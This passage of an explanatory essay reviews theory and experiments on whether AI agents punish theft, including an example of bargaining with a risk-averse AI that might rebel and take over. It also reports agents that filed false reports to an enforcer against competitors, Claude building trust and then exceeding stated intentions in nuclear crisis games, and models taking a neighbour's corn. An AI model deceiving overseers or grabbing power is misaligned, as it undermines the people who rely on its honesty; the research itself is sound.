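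Forethought makes the same point about an AI that might rebel against humans. If a risk-neutral AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent it from trying. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for far less. Forethought's example is an AI that values having *w* dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value the AI places on any outcome can never exceed 1, so controlling the universe is worth hardly more to it than having $1,000. Suppose a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 would then persuade it to cooperate. Forethought wants developers to train AIs to be risk averse for this reason. A victim of theft would also find it far easier to deter an AI from a large gamble if the AI had something modest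 to lose and little use for more.

Too much risk aversion could encourage small thefts. Forethought compares a 51% chance of a $394 payment with a 99% chance of stealing $10. The AI in its example prefers the payment. An AI ten times as risk averse would steal the $10, because it would value $10 at 63% of the most it could ever gain. Such an AI would be easy to keep away from the mine but might steal wire whenever it was unlikely to get caught.

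Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this kind of risk aversion into four language models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, gave them to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as the copy did. They aimed for the same degree of risk aversion as in Forethought's example, in which a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. The test questions offered gambles labelled "cooperate" (a likely moderate payoff), "rebel" (an unlikely large one) and "steal" (a very likely small one).

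Two of Google's Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as the copies that could read the description. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions, though their best versions did very well when the format changed. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on gambles close to its break-even point, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. No agent in these tests had anything stolen, so the tests show that training can change a model's attitude to risk, but not that this change would prevent theft.

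Without such training, many language models seem to be getting closer to risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral in their test. They think newer models are more likely to work out the expected value and choose accordingly. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices often depended surprisingly little on what the prizes were or whether there were legal constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and was more cautious and more sensitive to context.

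Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent. If the trend carries over, punishing AI thieves will work well against small thefts but poorly against attempts that have a small chance of an enormous gain.

### Other goals

Some of these results also apply to goals other than making paperclips. An AI that wanted as many decimals of pi as possible to be known, whoever calculated them, would lose nothing if a thief took its computers and used them equally well for the same calculation. Other goals give an agent even less reason to retaliate. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, which might welcome the theft of some. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If a thief took the milk, the agent would go back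 to the shop, because stopping to punish the thief would delay the delivery.

Gallow's main argument is about an agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance, so given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So if we know only that an agent has some goal, we can't conclude that it would rather punish a thief than ignore the theft.

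When Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row, Gallow does find that it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. The first tendency could favor or discourage retaliation, because punishing a thief might make other agents more predictable or might start an unpredictable feud. The second would make Sia less likely to give itself a revenge term.

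Gallow shows that a preference for having more choices later need not favour protecting resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so a randomly chosen Sia will probably play it.

One weakness of this argument is its assumption that we can't infer anything about how much Sia values one outcome from how much it values another. A real agent would probably value two worlds almost equally if they differed by a single paperclip. Developers also don't choose goals at random, as Gallow accepts.

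Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents would seek power. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything the alternative does and more. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Money and energy come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, so most agents would rather keep their wire than lose it, other things being equal.

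But retaliation uses up some resources to protect others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict an unknown agent's choice in every such trade-off. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, so it would retaliate only if theft might lead to one of those. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless would rather use its wire to pursue the few it wants than to retaliate.

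Agents with several goals are harder still to predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that an agent will pursue something useful doesn't tell us how far it would go to get it. An AI with values like Thorstad's might let a thief off when punishment would be profitable but cruel, or punish a thief at a loss because it thought the punishment was fair.

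## What artificial agents do when they can punish

So far, the owner of the wire has decided alone whether to punish. But deterrence can protect every potential victim, including those that never punish thieves, so each would rather another victim did the punishing.

### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose ten owners keep wire along the same road, and thieves who see one of them punish a theft become wary of all ten. Punishing today's thief would use 3,000 paperclips' worth of resources and prevent the loss of 6,000, or 600 per owner, so the group would gain 3,000. But an owner that punished the thief alone would give up 3,000 to save itself 600, so no owner would do so. If the ten split the work equally, each would give up 300 and save 600, but any one of them could gain more by dropping out while the other nine carried on.

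Having more potential punishers can even mean less punishment. Suppose punishing the thief would save each owner 4,000, enough to make it worthwhile for any one of them to punish alone. Each would still prefer that another owner did it. If they decide separately and all punish with the same probability, each must be equally well off punishing or waiting. That probability is 25% with two owners and about 3% with ten, so the share of thefts that go unpunished rises from 56% to 73%.

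The problem arises only when the benefit of punishing spreads to other owners. If thieves conclude only that this particular owner punishes, the owner keeps the whole benefit, as the AI did in the earlier examples. The problem also wouldn't stop an AI from punishing if it counted everyone's paperclips and its nine neighbours were paperclip factories.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call this the second-order free-rider problem and review the usual remedies. Owners can punish those who fail to punish, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. They can also let the punisher keep the thief's property, which in the first example would make up the punisher's loss if it were worth more than 2,400 paperclips. Reputation can also make up the loss if agents choose whom to deal with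 and prefer partners that have punished thieves, provided the extra business is worth more than 2,400. Or all ten can pay a shared enforcer 300 each in advance, so that anyone who hasn't paid can be identified before a theft happens.

When a shared enforcer relies on agents' reports, agents can mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing fleets, all run by an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained half the agents on bad advice and insecure code, and the other half on good advice and good code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the enforcer removed whoever was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to, and the enforcer removed well-behaved agents nearly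 as fast as the others. In the fishery, the badly trained agents mostly reported real offenders, perhaps because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest.

Ye and Steinhardt then had the enforcer keep a score of each agent's reliability and penalise repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best version removed the same share of bad agents as the simple enforcer but half as many good ones.

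### Punishers built in by a designer

A designer who controls some of the agents can avoid the free-rider problem by making those agents punish whether or not it benefits them. In the 1996 paper *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a warehouse whose robots must return every tool to its place. A new designer, under pressure to improve performance, adds robots that save time by not putting tools back. The first designer responds by building robots that punish offenders, making the punishment impossible to switch off, and telling everyone about it.

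In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, two law-abiding agents get 2 each. An agent that cheats a law-abiding one gets 10 and leaves it with −10, and two agents that cheat each other get −5 each. A punisher refuses to cooperate with a cheat, so the cheat gets −5. Compared with obeying the law, a cheat gains 8 when it meets an ordinary agent and loses 7 when it meets a punisher. Cheating is unprofitable if there are more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary law-abiding agents, so over half of the designer's agents must be punishers, though they never have to carry out the threat if it works.

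This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that the other agents maximise expected utility and know about the punishers. As with the two neighbours who could raid each other, the punisher gains immediately by punishing, since it gets −5 instead of −10.

Brafman and Tennenholtz treat learners separately because an agent that doesn't know the payoffs can't work out what a threat means and has to find out by acting. A teacher can then influence the learner only by changing the payoffs of its actions. If the wrong action yields 5 or 6, depending on what the teacher does, and the right one yields 3 or −2, no teaching will help. The same is true of a thief that gains more from stealing than any victim can take away.

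### Punishers that learn by trial and error

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied whether learning agents would start punishing on their own. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma over 2,000 ten-round episodes, each adjusting its behaviour to increase its own reward. Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partners, strangers, or both. Some versions also let agents choose partners by reputation, which rose when an agent cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

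Punishing took 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target, but an agent received a bonus for punishing a defector. When the bonus was 7, the punisher lost 3 overall. No group learned to punish, and none settled into cooperation, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. When the bonus was 12, the punisher gained 2 overall, and every group came to cooperate.

| Who could punish | Cooperation by the end | Total reward by the end |
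|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Lowest | Highest |
| Strangers only | Higher | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

In groups where only partners could punish, agents often punished cooperators at first. They learned to target defectors after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. Groups where strangers could also punish cooperated sooner, but their agents never stopped punishing some cooperators, which wasted reward.

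These agents are closer to the imagined maximiser than language models are, because each one learned to increase a fixed reward. The result counts against the idea that such an agent will discover deterrence by itself. Punishment spread only when the punisher was rewarded immediately, and an agent rewarded for punishing needs no deterrent motive. But the agents learned from experience with others that were learning at the same time, so a single agent would have had difficulty detecting that its punishments were changing anyone's behaviour. An AI that could reason about other agents might recognise the benefit of deterrence without having to discover it by trial and error.

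### Whether language models hit back

Most recent experiments use language models, whose training data includes a great deal about punishment and often about the games that researchers ask them to play. One common game is the public-goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* used a version in which groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and put some into a shared pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each of the four. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 per token, while the group gained 0.6. Players could then spend 1 token to reduce another player's total by 3.

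The study used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If the models had retaliated, those that were punished more in one round should have punished more in the next. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to +0.12 across the six sizes, so being punished explained less than 2% of the variation in punishing. The option to punish also lowered final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human experiments used for comparison.

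The researcher told players in the prompt that nobody would know who had punished them. A player therefore couldn't build a reputation for toughness or be sure of retaliating against the right target. The researcher's program also recorded a zero whenever it failed to find a number in a model's answer, so the models may have punished more than the totals suggest. The experiment is good evidence that these fairly small models don't reflexively pass punishment on, but it doesn't test whether a model would punish a known thief in front of others.

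The models also showed no sign of backward induction. The largest one contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but in nearly every test it contributed as usual in a round announced as the last. A model like this would not reproduce Selten's argument, in which punishing a theft known to be the last deters no one, so there is no reason to punish the one before it either, and so on back to the first. Much stronger models might, since a benchmark cited in the study found that they stop cooperating in the last round.

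Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a very similar public-goods game with other open-weight models. Adding punishment reduced final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the amount players could contribute. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

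The same work included the ultimatum game, which tests more directly whether a model punishes by calculation. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer is a small act of retaliation, since the responder gives up points to hurt the proposer. Two models, Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5, rejected almost every offer, even though the players met only once and a rejection could not deter anyone.

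Bin Tareaf then changed the rules so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting. A responder that maximised its points would reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it. Only one of the twelve models did this, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Qwen3-8B always accepted, even when that meant getting 10 points instead of 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it started accepting where people typically do in the original game. Most of these models were evidently not maximising points, so their punishments are weak evidence of what a maximiser would do.

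Small changes to a prompt also had large effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another model to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 points. A researcher who tried only one prompt could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a disposition to punish or forgive.

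### Reputation and fear of punishment

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) offers some evidence on why language models punish. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o played people who could punish a stranger's unfairness at their own expense. When the decision was private, so that punishing could not make the punisher look trustworthy, punishment fell by 16%. The researchers attribute this drop to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained to a wish to enforce fairness.

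A deterrent motive would explain little of the punishment that agents still carried out in private. Imitation of people could explain both that punishment and the additional punishment in public, because people also punish in private and care how they look. The personas in the prompt also made a large difference, since the agents punished every time without them.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) gave agents prompts describing how bold and how vengeful they were, then let them cheat, talk and punish one another. In groups where almost everyone cheated, agents punished those that had punished cheating, on the grounds that the punishers had disturbed the order. In another case, a cheat retaliated on behalf of a fellow cheat. Because the prompts specified how vengeful the agents were, the experiment can't show that vengefulness arises unprompted. But it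 illustrates why an owner should count a thief's possible allies when estimating the risk of retaliation.

### Whether agents choose to have punishment

*PAVE* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which language models could join either a group that punished free riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and took advantage of its other members. The free-rider argument predicts this behaviour in agents that calculate their own interest, but the result concerns whether agents accept punishment, not whether they would accept a loss to punish others.

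In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write their own rules. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public-goods game, a trading game or a game in which they gathered materials in a small grid world. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes to a shared constitution, which started blank, and all six voted on the proposals. In 30 runs, ten per game, no agent proposed that agents should give up some of their own resources to punish one another.

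For comparison, a program used the same model to write many constitutions, test them in simulation and improve the most successful ones. The best one for the public-goods game required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens every round, and to spend one token punishing a player that had contributed less. Groups with the program's constitutions for this game scored 0.472 on average, on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6. Groups that deliberated scored 0.376, and groups without a constitution scored 0.336.

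Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Yet 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The groups assumed that the simulation's overseer would enforce these penalties, but it never did. The agents seem to have been willing to see one another punished, but they proposed no rule that required the punisher to give up anything. The choice of games also matters, because only the ten public-goods groups had an action designed for punishing, and the trading game gave agents no direct way to harm one another.

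It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment produced the higher scores. In the public-goods game, the researchers measured conflict by the tokens players spent on punishment, and players spent none in any run. Either the threat worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, or agents contributed ten tokens simply because the constitution told them to. Testing a constitution with the contribution rule but not the punishment rule would help to separate these explanations.

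When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the agents kept following the evolved rules and did worse than groups with no rules. An expected-value maximiser would have stopped contributing and had no reason to punish others who stopped.

### Experiments with theft

Agents in the grid world could also steal from or attack one another, and thefts succeeded 40% of the time. Groups without a constitution averaged 2.7 attacks or thefts over 80 turns, groups that deliberated averaged 1.6, and groups with an evolved constitution had none. The evolved rule forbade attacking or stealing unless another agent had attacked first in the same turn. Niranjani and colleagues compare this rule to deterrence by a credible threat. But theft and attack were separate actions, so the rule didn't clearly allow the victim of a theft to respond. Obedience to the rule therefore explains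 the result at least as well as deterrence does.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a larger market, in which 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of three goods. It lost 1 point of utility for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or steal the goods by taking them and delivering nothing in return. In the prompt, agents were told that they had no loyalty to anyone and should maximise their own total utility.

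Ng and Shen compared eight versions of this market. In one, agents could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from any other agent, and everyone learned that a sanction had occurred. In another, two traders could hand a deal to a neutral mediator, which charged nothing and made sure both delivered. From round 51 on, the researchers gradually added "trolls", simple programs that always took the goods without paying, until there were 16 by the end.

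| Version of the market | Honest agents' average total over 200 rounds | First 50 rounds, before any trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents can cut ties with bad partners | 1,352 | 339 |
| Outside regulator | 1,288 | 318 |
| Communication only | 1,209 | 318 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 | 206 |
| Sanctions, 1 to inflict 3 | 685 | 189 |

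The agents that could use sanctions did worst. Ng and Shen attribute this to self-interested agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the agents had never used sanctions, they should have done about as well as agents that could only communicate, yet they were already far behind after 50 rounds, when there were no trolls to punish. They may have been sanctioning one another, or trading less for fear of being sanctioned. Sanctions also could not have deterred the trolls, because their programs ignored punishment.

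Each version was run only once, and on a single model, so luck may account for some of the ranking. The mediator's lead fits the earlier example, in which a lock worked better than retaliation. Cutting ties came second, and it gives up only future trade with a partner that has already cheated.

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), an older simulation, let language-model agents farm, trade, and rob each other of food and land. A victim could resist or give in, and the program decided who won any fight. It then gave the agents involved a memory of the robbery, so a robber that had lost could learn to leave that victim alone. However, resisting a robbery is defence, not retaliation. Other agents received no such memory, so a successful defence could deter them only if another agent told them about it.

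*HarvestBench* (2026) tested nine models in a game where they harvested corn and could also take it from a neighbour's field. All of them took some of the neighbour's corn, both with neutral instructions and with a prompt stressing morality. Only Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Sol took less than half the field, at 37% to 38%. The moral prompt made most models far less willing to kill animals that were in the way, but it had no significant effect on how much they stole. Taking the corn had almost no downside, so the game can't show how these models would respond to a neighbour that punished them. The results suggest that moral instructions alone may not protect an owner's property, at least where harvesting is the obvious aim of the game.

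A thief might also try to avoid retaliation by making amends. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could apologise and, in a second experiment, offer compensation. The models differed widely in when they apologised, and those that promised to cooperate didn't always do so. A victim deciding whether to punish a thief who apologises would do better to wait for repayment than to rely on the apology.

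### Nuclear threats

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested threats with far higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini led fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises over issues such as territory and scarce resources. Each side announced its intentions, then chose an action that could differ from them, and both remembered what had happened before. In almost every game, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons. When one side did, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time and more often escalated. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved yielding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

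The 25% figure is weaker evidence about deterrence than it may seem. It covers only cases in which one side had already used a nuclear weapon, so it leaves out any attack that fear of such weapons prevented. Payne also notes that the models used the weapons mainly to take territory. Making an opponent give something up may well be harder than persuading it not to take something, which is all the owner of the wire wants. The models' training data presumably also included many accounts of Cold War crises, and the models may have been imitating a leader in one. Gemini's approach closely resembled President Nixon's attempt to seem irrational.

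Reputation affected how the models treated each other. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced and avoided escalating. Its opponents learned to expect this and escalated further than it would, much as thieves would take advantage of an owner known never to punish. Claude built trust by keeping its word while the stakes were low, then went well beyond its stated intentions once the conflict grew.

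Unlike a weak agent in Kreps and Wilson's reputation game, GPT-5.2 became much more willing to fight as a deadline approached, apparently because it expected to lose for good if it held back. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay passive, but shortly afterwards GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack.
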